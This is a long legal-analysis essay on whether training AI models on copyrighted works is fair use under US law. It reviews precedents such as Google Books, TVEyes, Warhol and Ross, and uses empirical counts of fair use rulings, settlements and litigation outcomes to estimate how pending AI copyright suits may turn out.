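Judge Pierre Leval wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), where he said that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". He had introduced the term "transformative" into fair use law in a 1990 article, but he did not always side with copiers. As a trial judge, he had ruled against Texaco in 1992.

Leval considered the search index and the snippets separately. He found the index highly transformative because it gave people information about books that they would have struggled to find otherwise. Google had to copy every book in full, since a search of only half a book could miss a word that appears in the other half. Under the third factor, he gave less weight to how much Google had copied than to how much the public could see.

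The snippets were harder to justify because they displayed the authors' own words. Leval thought they helped searchers judge whether a book was relevant. A book that mentions "Einstein" 39 times may be about physics, or its author may have a cat named Einstein, and a few lines of text will show which. Google had also made the snippets a poor substitute for the book. It permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in ten, showed the same three snippets no matter how often someone repeated a search, and turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and short poems. The authors' lawyers paid researchers to search for weeks, and they recovered less than 16% of any book, mostly in scattered pieces.

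On market harm, the court accepted that snippets might cause "some loss of sales", as the U.S. Copyright Office notes in its case summary, but found them unlikely to replace the book. The authors also claimed that Google had deprived them of licence fees for search. Leval answered that the licences they cited covered very different services, and that an author has no exclusive right to supply information about a book.

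He limited the ruling to the service "as presently structured" and to the evidence before him, so forecasters can't read it as a general rule that a company may copy millions of works for a computer to process. A developer that relies on *Google Books* will have to show that its product gives users as little of the originals as Google's did.

### Other cases of copying for a machine

*Google Books* is one of the cases in which a company copied whole works so that a computer could process them. *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, by Jacqueline Charlesworth, reviews the ones that AI developers cite. Charlesworth is a former general counsel of the Copyright Office and thinks the developers should lose.

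The oldest is *Sega v. Accolade*. Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's console, so its engineers copied Sega's game programs and took them apart to learn what made a game run on it. They found a short piece of code that the console required, and Accolade put only that piece into its own games. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use because there was no other way to reach the unprotected parts of the code. In 2000 the same court applied this reasoning to Connectix, which had copied the software in Sony's PlayStation to build a program that played PlayStation games on a computer.

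The next cases involved image search. The search engine Arriba copied a photographer's pictures and showed small, low-quality versions in its results, and Google later did the same with photographs owned by a company called Perfect 10. The Ninth Circuit treated the thumbnails as a way of finding pictures and ruled for the search engine both times. In *A.V. v. iParadigms*, students sued over Turnitin, a service that stored their school papers and compared new ones against them to detect plagiarism. They lost in 2009 because the service's use of the papers was unrelated to their creative content. In *HathiTrust*, libraries had pooled the scans that Google made for them. Their search tool displayed only page numbers and the number of times a word appeared, without any of the text, and the appeals court in New York approved it in 2014.

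Copiers won all seven of these cases, which is unsurprising because the list consists of precedents that developers cite in their favour. Copiers have also lost cases that fit the same description. TVEyes recorded nearly all television broadcasts and their captions so that subscribers could search for a word and watch the clips in which someone said it. The trial judge thought most of this was fair. In 2018 the appeals court that had ruled for Google disagreed, because subscribers could watch nearly everything they wanted from Fox's news programmes. The court also reasoned that if customers paid TVEyes well for such a service, Fox could have charged for it.

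The Internet Archive scanned printed books and lent out the digital copies. It normally lent no more copies of a book at a time than it and its partner libraries held in print, but it dropped that limit for several weeks early in the Covid pandemic. Four publishers sued, and in September 2024 the federal appeals court in New York held that turning a printed book into a digital one is not transformative. The Archive lost even though it is a nonprofit library and charged nothing for the loans.

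| Case | What the copier copied | What users received | Copier won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega* (1992) | Game programs | Accolade's own games | Yes |
| *Connectix* (2000) | Console software | A program for playing Sony games | Yes |
| *Kelly v. Arriba* (2003) | Photographs | Thumbnails and links | Yes |
| *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) | Photographs | Thumbnails and links | Yes |
| *iParadigms* (2009) | Student papers | Reports of matching text | Yes |
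| *HathiTrust* (2014) | Books | Page numbers and word counts | Yes |
| *Google Books* (2015) | Books | Word counts and snippets | Yes |
| *TVEyes* (2018) | Television broadcasts | Video clips | No |
| *Internet Archive* (2024) | Books | Whole books on loan | No |
| *Ross* (2026) | Legal headnotes | Passages from court opinions | No |

Adding *TVEyes* and *Internet Archive* lowers the copiers' record from 100% to seven wins in nine, or 78%. Adding *Ross* lowers it to 70%. Whether to count more cases depends on what counts as copying for a machine's use. MP3.com and ReDigi also copied whole works onto servers, and both lost. VidAngel, which bought DVDs, copied the films onto servers and streamed them without objectionable scenes, lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2017. Counting these three losses lowers the record to seven wins in 13, or 54%.

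The seven wins are also not fully independent. *Connectix* followed *Sega*, *Perfect 10* followed *Kelly*, and *Google Books* followed *HathiTrust*, which involved many of the same scans and two of the same three judges. If each pair counts once, copiers won four of the first six disputes, or four of seven if *Ross* is included. These percentages are too imprecise to use alone, but they are all well below the perfect record a reader would infer from a developer's brief.

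*Ross* shows that a developer whose chatbot never repeats its training data can still lose, at least if it competes directly with the plaintiff. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, but Ross lost, largely because it had set out to compete with Westlaw. In earlier cases, the outcome seemed to depend on what users received. Copiers won when users got a search result or a new product, and lost when users got the work itself.

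### What *Oracle* and *Warhol* did to the older cases

Most of these cases depended partly on whether a use was transformative, and judges have never fully agreed on how much that should matter. The law professor Glynn Lunney describes a split among the appeals courts in the decades after *Campbell*. Some used the idea to expand fair use, while others doubted its value and kept fair use narrower. The Seventh Circuit in Chicago, for example, preferred to ask whether the copy complements the original, as a nail complements a hammer. Leval replied that a film also complements the novel it is based on, but the studio still needs a licence. Because the appeals courts differ, a precedent's value as a guide depends partly on where the new case is heard.

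The Supreme Court has since decided two cases with conflicting implications for AI training. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a widely used programming system, into its Android phone software so that programmers could use the Java commands they already knew. The justices ruled for Google, reversing an appeals court that had ruled for Oracle. The decision helps AI developers because it treats the creation of a new technology as a legitimate purpose for copying. But the justices stressed that this sort of code is far from the core of copyright. Charlesworth cites Jane Ginsburg of Columbia Law School, who thinks the result was much the same as if they had found the code unprotected. Novels and songs are at the core of copyright, so *Oracle* is weaker evidence about them.

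*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) favours copyright owners. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith for a single use of her portrait of the musician Prince as an artist's reference. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series from it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series for a magazine cover, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning. The Supreme Court ruled that a new meaning is not enough when the copy serves much the same commercial purpose as the original, here a magazine portrait of Prince. It added that the copier also needs a good reason for using that particular work.

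*Warhol* mostly weakens earlier cases as precedents where artists won by adding a new message. The search engine cases are safer, since a thumbnail or a word count plainly has a different function from the original. Leval had also anticipated much of the Court's reasoning in 2015, when he warned against taking the word "transformative" too literally and required anyone who copies to justify the copying. Google would probably still win today, but a company trying to extend its victory to a new kind of product will find it harder, as Ross did.

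The justices also considered only the 2016 licence and expressed no view on whether Warhol was entitled to make the pictures. If judges examine each use separately, split rulings like the one in *Bartz* should become more common.

Both appeals court rulings in the table that came after *Warhol* went against the copier. Two rulings are a small sample, and neither involved generative AI, but they are still a reason to give recent cases more weight than those from 1992 or 2003.

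### The case for the comparison

Matthew Sag, a law professor whose work Charlesworth quotes to dispute, makes the best-known argument for treating AI training like Google's scanning. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts, ideas and style free for anyone to use. The harm copyright is meant to prevent occurs when the public receives that expression from someone else. If a computer processes a book and nobody reads the copy, the public hasn't received the author's expression. Sag concludes that US courts have consistently allowed technical copying that does "not communicate an author's original expression to a new audience". He calls this non-expressive use.

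On this view, a developer copies books to find patterns across all of them, such as how sentences fit together or which facts tend to occur together, and the model then writes something new. Sag accepts that a model might memorise its training data, and says developers have a legal and ethical duty to build models that learn abstract features instead. He has also acknowledged that *Google Books* and *HathiTrust* depended on their particular facts.

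Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey add a practical argument in a 2021 article. They argue that a training collection contains too many works for anyone to negotiate a licence for each, so requiring licences would prevent developers from building the system and owners still would not get paid. The growing trade in training licences has weakened this argument for large publishers and record companies, but it still has force for the millions of people who have posted a few paragraphs online. Lemley, who has since defended the image generator company Stability AI in court, conceded in the same article that training a system to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande raises a "tougher" question.

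Edward Lee, the law professor behind the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, focuses less on what a model extracts than on why people train it. After decades of disappointing results, university researchers discovered that AI systems improve when they train on much larger and more varied collections of data. Lee asks whether that research was fair use. If it was not, a company has no hope of defending the same practice. If it was, he argues, judges should reject any claim that training can never be transformative, since the purpose of training is to develop a new technology, as in *Oracle*. He uses *Warhol* to argue that training and outputs should be judged separately, so a chatbot that recites an article may infringe even if its training did not. He also thinks the market dilution theory is unconstitutional, because copyright gives authors rights over their own writings and does not protect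 them from competitors who copy nothing.

Lee's argument explains why a judge might excuse training without first deciding what is inside a model. It is less convincing when it moves from universities to companies, because Texaco's scientists also copied articles for research and the company still lost.

### The case against the comparison

Charlesworth accepts that Google deserved to win. She argues that every precedent the AI developers cite concerned copying for a function, such as search or compatibility, that had nothing to do with the works' artistic value. Arriba's image search did not depend on whether a photograph was beautiful, and Turnitin's plagiarism detection did not depend on whether an essay was well written. She argues that AI developers do care about the quality of the works they copy, because a model's ability to write depends on the writing it has processed.

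She also rejects the idea that a model keeps only information about its training works. A table listing every word of *Pride and Prejudice* in order is information about the novel, but anyone can write out the novel from it. In her view, at some point "information about a work is the work". Robert Brauneis, another law professor, distinguishes information about a book, such as its length, from information drawn from its text. He says training is "anything but indifferent to the author's expressive choices".

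Her most useful legal point is that no rule allows copying whenever the final product infringes nothing. Sy Damle, a lawyer for AI companies, had told Congress that an "unbroken line of cases" allows it. But the judges in *Sega* said that copying at an intermediate stage may infringe regardless of the end product, and they excused Accolade because it needed access to unprotected code. Damle's claim did roughly match how cases turned out until *Ross*. A forecaster can use that pattern, but should expect it to break more easily than a legal rule would.

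The example of *Pride and Prejudice* only partly supports Charlesworth's argument. A complete table of a novel's words is certainly a copy of it, but a model is usually much smaller than its training collection and can't hold every work in that form, though it may hold some, particularly those that appear many times in the data. Sag's account understates what models learn, since a model that can print an article nearly word for word has evidently learned more than facts and grammar.

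### The facts they disagree about

Much of the scholars' disagreement is about evidence, including how much of a particular work a model retains. Lawyers can test this by trying to extract the work, as the plaintiffs' researchers in *Google Books* did with Google's snippets. The results vary by model and work. Llama reproduced almost nothing from the plaintiffs' books in *Kadrey*, while GPT-4 reproduced long passages from the *Times*. *Google Books* is a much better guide to cases where a model reproduces almost nothing than to cases where it reproduces long passages. A product that retrieves current articles and passes on their contents looks more like TVEyes.

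Sag and Brauneis also disagree about what makes the training works valuable. Sag's description would be persuasive if a developer could swap one set of novels for another, or for plain factual prose, and get an equally good model. Brauneis is right that the authors' choices matter if the model gets noticeably worse without well-written books. Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics supports Sag. Developers could run these comparisons, and copyright owners' lawyers have good reason to ask for the results.

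Finally, they disagree about whether people use the outputs in place of the originals. Nobody could read a book through Google's snippets, and the index helped some readers find books to buy. But a chatbot can answer a question that would have sent someone to a newspaper's website, or write a romance for someone who would otherwise have bought one. Charlesworth counts such competition as harm, while Lee says copyright does not cover it unless the output copies something. This is a legal disagreement, though the size of the loss is a factual question.

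## What do large samples of copyright cases say about the odds?

Copiers won 54% to 100% of the cases about copying for a machine, depending on who drew up the list. Several law professors have instead counted every fair use opinion they could find. Their samples are large, and nobody picked the cases to support an argument about AI. But most of these cases look nothing like a suit over AI training, and most copyright disputes never lead to a fair use opinion.

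### Forty-two years of fair use opinions

Barton Beebe of New York University made the most thorough count of fair use opinions. The latest version (Beebe 2020) covers all 579 reported federal opinions from 1978 through 2019 that made substantial use of the four factors. They came from 435 cases. Trial courts wrote 433 of the opinions, appeals courts 139 and the Supreme Court seven.

Judges found fair use in 40.2% of the opinions and rejected it in 44.9%. In most of the others, they left disputed facts for a trial or gave a mixed ruling. Since 99 of the cases produced more than one opinion, Beebe thinks it may be better to count only the last opinion in each case. On that count, judges found fair use in 38.2% and rejected it in 46.2%. Because some rulings went neither way, a 38% chance of a fair use finding doesn't mean the owner has a 62% chance of winning. Without those rulings, the share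 finding fair use rises to 45%.

The rate varies widely with what the judge was deciding. This table covers the last opinion in each case and leaves out motions to dismiss and a few miscellaneous rulings.

| What the judge was deciding | Opinions | Fair use | Not fair use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction (an early order to stop copying) | 57 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| Summary judgment, only the owner asked | 61 | – | 80.3% |
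| Summary judgment, only the copier asked | 85 | 69.4% | – |
| Summary judgment, both asked | 120 | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| Trial before a judge without a jury | 47 | 25.5% | 74.5% |

The dashes mark results that nobody requested, since a judge who denies the only request normally leaves the question open. A party that asks alone gets its ruling seven or eight times in ten, probably because parties tend to ask alone when they have the better case. When both sides ask, they win almost equally often. Both sides have asked for a ruling in the lyrics case before Lee and in the combined cases before Stein, so the row for requests from both sides is the closest match for the two pending decisions.

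Of the 52 trial court opinions from 2018 and 2019, 32 were about copied photographs. A typical defendant in these cases is a website that used a picture without paying for it, and there is little reason to expect its odds to match those of a company that trained a language model on millions of books.

Everyday rulings also don't always follow the landmark cases. The Supreme Court backed away from *Sony*'s presumption against commercial copying in 1994, but Beebe found 37 later opinions that still cited it in its original form, 26 of them from after 2005. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a judge's opinion will reflect the latest Supreme Court decision.

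### Appeals and judges

Beebe found that appeals courts overturn fair use rulings about as often as other civil rulings, despite fair use's reputation for being wildly unpredictable. They reversed the trial court in 31.3% of their fair use opinions over the whole period. The rate was 33.8% through 2005 and 27.3% afterwards, though the drop is small enough to be chance. Roughly two out of three trial rulings that reach an appeals court stand, as the ruling against Ross did. These figures cover only appealed rulings, so they leave out settled cases such as *Bartz*.

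Beebe also tested whether a judge's background predicts the result. He found no significant relation between the result and the judge's ideology, age or race, or the party of the president who appointed the judge. Male judges found fair use in 43.1% of their opinions and female judges in 28.2%, but he could be much less confident in that difference after accounting for the facts of the cases. A forecaster who applied the rate for female judges to Judge Lee would have been relying on a difference that may come from the mix of cases men and women heard.

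### Other counts, and why they differ

*Is Transformative Use Eating the World?* (Asay, Sloan and Sobczak, 2020) reports that courts found fair use in 222 of 441 opinions from 1991 to 2017, or 50.3%. That rate is better for AI developers than the 40% in Beebe's 579 opinions, mostly because the paper left out opinions in which the judge found the facts too disputed to decide. Under the same rule, Beebe's figure rises to 47%.

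Matthew Sag, who argues that AI training is a non-expressive use, published a count of trial court opinions in 2012. Travis reports in *Reliable Sources?* that defendants had won almost exactly 40% of the time over three decades. The three counts overlap heavily, so they don't independently confirm one another, but they suggest that the overall rate doesn't depend much on who reads the opinions.

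Hannibal Travis argues that fair use has declined since 2017, and suspects that alarm about "fake news" made judges more protective of established media. To test this, he counted how often certain Westlaw headnotes, editorial summaries like those Ross copied, appeared in federal opinions. Three headnotes that tend to hurt a fair use defence appeared 133 times from 2010 to 2016 and 194 times from 2017 to 2024, a 46% increase. Three that tend to help it rose 36%, from 70 to 95.

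Travis's count is weak evidence that copiers now lose more often, because it covers points of law rather than case results. The share of headnotes helpful to copiers fell only from 34% in the earlier period to 33% in the later one, and Travis did not test whether chance could explain the difference. Beebe counted results and found no clear trend through 2019.

The copiers' losses in *Internet Archive* and *Ross*, both after *Warhol*, are a better reason to suspect a decline. But Authors Alliance's *A Comprehensive Review of Post-Warhol Appellate Decisions on the First Factor*, which covers fair use appeals of all kinds, found twelve appeals court opinions between September 2023 and January 2026, and copiers won seven of them. The judges called the use transformative in six of those wins and didn't discuss the question in the seventh. They found the use not transformative in all five losses.

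One of those five losses has since become a win. The Tenth Circuit had ruled against Netflix over a video clip in its documentary series *Tiger King*, but it withdrew that opinion and in 2026 found fair use, as Travis notes. With that correction and *Ross* added, copiers have won eight of 13 rulings, or 62%. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, concludes that *Warhol* has changed little. Thirteen rulings are too few to show that copiers' odds have improved, and three of the original twelve set no precedent, but the results make it hard to argue that *Warhol* has turned the appeals courts against fair use in general.

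### Which factor goes with winning?

Market harm, the fourth fair use factor, tracks the result more closely than any other factor. Beebe looked at the 354 opinions that decided fair use and that no higher court reversed. The fourth factor went against the copier in 169 of them, and the copier lost all but three. It favoured the copier in 154, and the copier won 145 of those. The first factor, purpose, tracks the result nearly as closely. Across all 579 opinions, the two factors favoured opposite sides only 44 times. In those 44 opinions, the overall result followed market harm in half and purpose in 36%, and the judge left fair use undecided in the rest.

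Beebe observes that courts have never developed a set of specific findings to make under the fourth factor. Judges typically use it to pull together what they have already concluded under the other three. A fourth-factor finding reached this way will match the final result almost automatically, so the match doesn't show that evidence about markets decides most cases.

Chhabria's dilution theory would depart from that habit, because a judge could find the use highly transformative and still hold the fourth factor against the copier. This combination was very rare in the cases behind the old correlations. Beebe found only six such opinions since 1994.

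### How the odds move with the class

A forecaster can choose among many classes in these studies, and the answer ranges from 10% to 96%.

| Class of opinions | Counted by | Number | Undecided rulings included? | Fair use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All opinions | Beebe | 579 | Yes | 40% |
| Last opinion in each case | Beebe | 435 | Yes | 38% |
| Last opinion, Second Circuit courts | Beebe | 124 | Yes | 42% |
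| Injunctions and bench trials, long fair use analysis | Beebe | 60 | Yes | 45% |
| Commercial use | Beebe | 233 | No | 37% |
| Whole work copied | Beebe | 148 | No | 41% |
| All decided opinions | Asay and colleagues | 441 | No | 50% |
| Second Circuit courts | Asay and colleagues | 110 | No | 58% |
| Ninth Circuit courts | Asay and colleagues | 137 | No | 45% |
| Use found transformative, since 1994 | Beebe | 78 | No | 96% |
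| Use found transformative | Asay and colleagues | 152 | No | 91% |
| Use found not transformative | Asay and colleagues | 161 | No | 10% |

Location matters less than the table suggests. Someone forecasting the *New York Times* case could quote 42% or 58% for the same group of courts, or 48% if they used all of Beebe's Second Circuit opinions. Beebe found a statistically significant gap between those courts and the rest of the country when he counted every opinion. When he counted only the last opinion in each case, the gap shrank to about five points, which could easily be chance. The most generous courts in the Asay count were those of the Fourth Circuit (Maryland, Virginia and nearby states), at 74%, but that figure comes from only 31 opinions.

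For the row on long analyses, Beebe tried to exclude frivolous defences. He reasoned that judges spend few words on a hopeless argument, so he took opinions from preliminary injunctions and bench trials, where copiers' win rates are low, and kept only those that devoted a good share of their length to fair use. Copiers won in about 34% of all the preliminary injunction and bench trial opinions, 37% of those that spent at least a tenth of their words on fair use, and 45% of those that spent at least two-fifths. Beebe admits that the filter is imperfect, because judges generally need more words to accept the defence than to reject it. Some of the rise therefore comes from selecting opinions by their result.

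AI training involves both commercial use and the copying of whole works, and copiers' win rates in both categories are higher than one might expect. Copiers who took an entire work won 41% of the decided opinions. The counts don't include a separate win rate for commercial copiers who took whole works to build a new technology.

### Why "transformative" is a poor predictor

Developers can cite *An Empirical Study of Transformative Use in Copyright Law* (Liu, 2019), which examined all reported decisions on transformative use through the start of 2017. Of the decisions that found the use transformative and settled whether it was fair, 94% ended in fair use. The 91% and 96% in the table are the same rate for slightly different samples.

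Forecasting from a finding that a use is transformative is nearly circular, because the judge makes that finding in the same opinion that decides whether the use is fair. Before then, the forecaster has to estimate the chance that the judge will find the use transformative. In the Asay count, judges did so in 152 of the 313 opinions that answered the question. Combining a 91% chance of winning in those cases with a 10% chance in the others gives an overall chance of 49%, the same estimate we started with.

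Judges may also decide who should win before they decide whether a use is "transformative". Liu found that judges differ widely over what the word means, and he thinks they welcome the vagueness because it lets them act on intuition while appearing to follow precedent. Beebe's three exceptions fit this suspicion. In all three, judges found the use transformative but played down that finding and ruled against the copier. In *TVEyes*, for example, the judges called the service only "somewhat transformative".

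Beebe also has evidence that judges don't simply pick a winner and then fill in the factors to match. If they did, all four factors would usually favour the same side. They often don't, and judges openly admit when a factor goes against their conclusion. Asay and colleagues reply that a judge can discount a factor without changing which side it favours. For example, the judge can say that the work is highly creative, which favours the owner, and then give that factor almost no weight because the use is transformative.

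Sag's study avoided much of this problem by using only facts that the parties could know before the ruling, such as whether the copier had shifted the work to a different creative purpose and whether the use was directly commercial. These facts helped predict results, but far less than the label does. Defendants who made no direct commercial use won about 47% of the time, compared with 40% overall. Sag and Beebe both found that copiers do better against an individual owner than against a company. Neither result explains why, and companies may simply have better lawyers or bring stronger cases. If the pattern holds for AI, developers would do better against novelists than against newspapers.

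### The disputes that never reach a ruling

The evidence so far comes only from disputes in which a judge wrote an opinion on fair use. Those disputes differ from the rest, and some of the differences raise the rate while others lower it.

Weak defences push down the overall fair use win rate of 38%. A defendant can add fair use to a list of defences at almost no cost, and a conscientious judge will work through all four factors even when the argument is absurd. Beebe suggests this is why copiers win only one in four of the final bench trial opinions. Fair use is central to the AI cases, where most of the money depends on it, so the overall rate is probably too low for a well-funded developer, though nobody has measured by how much.

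Settlement pushes the win rate towards one half, according to a theory that the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein published in 1984. Suppose a win would be worth *J* to the copyright owner and would cost the copier the same. The owner estimates its chance of winning at *p*, while the copier estimates the owner's chance at *q*. Going to judgment would cost the owner *a* and the copier *b*.

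1. The owner will accept any offer above *pJ* − *a*, which is what it expects to have left after a fight.
2. The copier will pay anything up to *qJ* + *b*, which is what it expects a fight to cost.
3. They can therefore make a deal unless *pJ* − *a* is greater than *qJ* + *b*. Rearranged, this means that they fight only if *p* − *q* is greater than (*a* + *b*)/*J*.

With $10 million at stake and each side facing $1 million in costs, a case reaches judgment only if the owner thinks its chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the copier thinks it is. The two sides seldom disagree that much in a lopsided case, because competent lawyers on both sides can see who will win. They do so mostly when the facts are close to the legal line and each side reads them in its own favour. The cases that reach judgment are therefore mostly close ones, and owners win about half of them,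 even if they would have won nine-tenths of all disputes.

If Priest and Klein are right, the 50.3% rate in the Asay count is not evidence that the law is balanced between owners and copiers. If the Supreme Court made fair use much broader, owners would drop or cheaply settle the claims that had become hopeless, new disputes would arise near the new limit of fair use, and the rate would drift back towards 50%. A long flat trend, like the one Beebe found, is therefore compatible with large changes in what people may copy.

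The theory assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake and care only about average gains and losses, and neither assumption fits the AI suits well. A developer that loses on appeal would face claims from many other owners, so it has a strong reason to settle its weak cases and fight the ones it expects to win. That would raise the developers' win rate above one half without making training any more lawful. Large publishers and record companies have a similar reason to choose their test cases carefully, which would lower the developers' win rate. The theory also predicts that higher stakes make settlement less likely, since *J* is in the denominator, yet Anthropic settled to avoid a small chance of ruin, a risk that a comparison of averages leaves out.

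### How copyright suits end, and how long they take

Court dockets give a better idea of what happens to lawsuits than judicial opinions do, because they include suits that ended without an opinion. James Gibson and Christopher Cotropia of the University of Richmond collected the pleadings and dockets of copyright suits filed from 2005 through 2008. Gibson (2013) reported preliminary results from about 1,000 of those suits, leaving the record companies' suits against individual file sharers out of several comparisons. Almost eight in ten suits ended by settlement, agreed judgment or voluntary dismissal. Many of the dismissals were no doubt settlements too, since the parties don't have to tell the court about a deal.

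*Copyright's Topography* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2014) covers more than 900 copyright suits. Only 3.79% of them went to trial, though this was more than the 1.4% for federal civil suits in general. The median copyright suit lasted 294 days, about 30% longer than the median civil suit. In about half of the copyright suits, a judge never had to decide a contested issue of any substance.

The legal data company Lex Machina has counted many more. Managing IP's *US copyright litigation report reveals file sharing cases now outnumber all others* gives its results for 14,669 suits that had ended since 2009:

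| How the suit ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Probable settlement | 64.1% |
| Win for the party claiming infringement | 22.3% |
| Procedural ending | 10.8% |
| Win for the accused party | 2.8% |

Claimants won eight times as often as the people they accused, while the record in fair use opinions is nearly even. Default judgments, which a court enters when the defendant never responds, and consent judgments, to which the defendant agrees, accounted for 80% of all the damages. Many of the claimants' wins evidently came against people who didn't contest the case, which explains the difference. OpenAI and Google do contest their cases, so the eight-to-one ratio is almost useless for forecasting how they will fare.

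File-sharing suits also raise the settlement rate. People accused of illegal downloading settled 90.6% of the time, according to FindLaw, and such suits were a large part of the total. So the rate for other copyright suits must be below 64.1% by Lex Machina's definition, which appears narrower than Gibson's.

Fair use opinions are unusual. The 14,669 suits ended over slightly less than six years, or roughly 2,500 a year. Trial courts issued 25 fair use opinions in 2018 and 27 in 2019. Although the years don't match, the comparison suggests about one opinion for every hundred suits. The rate is already higher among the AI suits, with rulings in three of 139 cases and two more motions pending.

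The AI suits are also much slower. The Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI has gone more than three years without a fair use ruling, nearly four times Gibson's median of 294 days. *Ross* took more than six years to get through its appeal. Gibson's sample includes many suits against bars and restaurants for playing music without a licence, which end quickly. Lex Machina's median time to trial, 2.1 years, is a better starting point for a contested case, but even that looks short for the AI suits.

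About two-thirds of the 139 suits on the August map had been there for roughly a year or less, so its tally of two full settlements does not show that AI suits are unlikely to settle. Calculating a settlement rate from only the AI suits that have ended would be the opposite mistake, because suits that end quickly enter that count first. Cotropia and Gibson reduced this problem by selecting suits by filing date and looking at their outcomes several years later. The same method would give a reliable settlement rate for the AI suits filed in 2023 and 2024, but only once most of them have ended.

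## Which features make a past case a good guide?

Beebe's sample is large because it includes every kind of copying. The well-known fights over new copying technology are far fewer, but they look more like AI training, so a forecaster may prefer to look for what their winners had in common. A feature is useful if people can see it before the ruling and cases that share it usually end the same way.

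The table scores 12 of these fights on six features that often come up in arguments about AI. "Pirated" means the copies came from someone with no right to distribute them. Licences count as on sale if, when the court ruled, owners were already selling permission for much the same use. Damages are "ruinous" if losing would probably have put the defendant out of business.

| Dispute | Source | Users get the work? | Licences on sale? | Who copies? | Possible damages | Wide use? | Won in court | Owners paid in the end? |
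|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player pianos (1908) | Lawful | Yes | No | Firm | Unclear | Yes | Defendant | Yes, by statute |
| Cable television (1974) | Lawful | Yes | No | Firm | Unclear | Yes | Defendant | Yes, by statute |
| Library photocopying (1975) | Lawful | Yes | No | Library | Bearable | Yes | Defendant | Mostly not |
| *Sony* (1984) | Lawful | Yes | No | User | Bearable | Yes | Defendant | No |
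| *Texaco* (1994) | Lawful | Yes | Yes | Firm | Bearable | Yes | Owner | Yes, by licence |
| *Diamond* (1999) | Lawful | Yes | No | User | Bearable | No | Defendant | No |
| *MP3.com* (2000) | Lawful | Yes | Yes | Firm | Ruinous | No | Owner | Yes |
| *Napster* (2001) | Pirated | Yes | Yes | User | Ruinous | Yes | Owner | Yes, by licensed shops |
| *Grokster* (2005) | Pirated | Yes | Yes | User | Ruinous | Yes | Owner | Yes, by licensed shops |
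| *Google Books* (2015) | Lawful | Snippets only | No | Firm | Bearable | Yes | Defendant | Authors were not |
| *ReDigi* (2018) | Lawful | Yes | Yes | Firm | Ruinous | No | Owner | No |
| *Cox* (2026) | Pirated | Yes | Yes | User | Bearable | Yes | Defendant | No |

Some cells are debatable. Aeolian had signed up more than 80 publishers in case piano-roll rights turned out to exist, so someone else might answer "yes" to licences for player pianos. Napster's users could rarely buy a single song, but Universal had licensed an online music service three months before the appeals court ruled, so Napster gets a "yes".

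Defendants won seven of the 12 fights. In nine of the 12, owners were paid if they won in court and not paid if they lost. Among the three exceptions, owners lost the player piano and cable cases, but Congress then required payment. In the third, the record companies won against ReDigi, but no licensed trade in second-hand music files followed. To predict whether owners will be paid, a forecaster should first estimate the likely ruling, then consider separately whether Congress will pass a statute.

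### The features one at a time

Lee and Grimmelmann discussed most of these features in their article for Understanding AI, before any court had decided whether AI training was fair use. The training rulings in *Ross*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are therefore a real but very small test of those features.

| Feature | Defendants' wins with it | Defendants' wins without it | AI training rulings that fit the pattern |
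|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful source | 6 of 9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Users get the work | 6 of 11 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Licences on sale | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Firm or library makes the copy | 4 of 7 | 3 of 5 | No pattern to test |
| Ruinous damages | 0 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Wide use | 6 of 9 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The damages row leaves out the two unclear cases. The source row leaves out *Ross* because copying through a contractor fits neither label.

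Whether copyright owners had a licence to sell has been the best predictor of who won. Defendants won every case in which owners had none and lost five of the six in which they had one. The exception is *Cox*, which was about whether an internet provider was liable for its customers' infringement, so the licence market hardly mattered. Lee and Grimmelmann pointed out that judges counted lost licence fees as harm only where people were already paying them.

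The pattern then failed in both generative AI rulings. The Copyright Alliance lists OpenAI's July 2023 deal with the Associated Press and Amazon's May 2025 deal with the *New York Times*, so AI companies were already buying licences by June 2025, but Alsup and Chhabria still rejected the lost-fee argument. *Ross* only just fits the pattern. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters argued that a market existed because Ross had paid a third party after being refused a licence, while Ross said that nobody else had ever used headnotes to train AI.

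Perhaps the old pattern was partly luck, or perhaps these two judges disagreed with the New York courts that decided *Texaco* and *MP3.com*. If they disagreed, the pattern could well return in Stein's courtroom, because he, unlike them, must follow *Texaco*.

The effect of what users receive is harder to judge, because in the table only Google kept most of the work from its users. The image search engines, Turnitin and HathiTrust also kept full copies to themselves and won, so withholding the work seems to be a real advantage. Delivering the whole work predicts very little, since Sony won even though its customers watched whole films, but MP3.com lost after letting customers hear whole songs.

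*Ross* is a counterexample in the other direction, because the trial judge gave Ross credit under the third fair use factor for keeping the headnotes from its customers, as Frankfurt Kurnit explains, but still ruled against it. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Matthew Sag complains that the judge barely explained why the copying differed from Turnitin's, HathiTrust's or Google's. The closest he found to an explanation was that Ross used the headnotes to find relevant opinions, much as Westlaw does.

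Whether a chatbot or an image generator gives users copies of the works it was trained on is also a matter of degree. Lee and Grimmelmann asked Stable Diffusion and GPT-4 for an Italian plumber from a video game, without naming a character, and both produced Nintendo's Mario. A model can reproduce the most famous works in its training data but few of the others. IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* suggests that experts could run text-matching software on large sets of real prompts and outputs. The resulting rate of copying would be more useful to a forecaster than a few striking examples that the plaintiffs went looking for.

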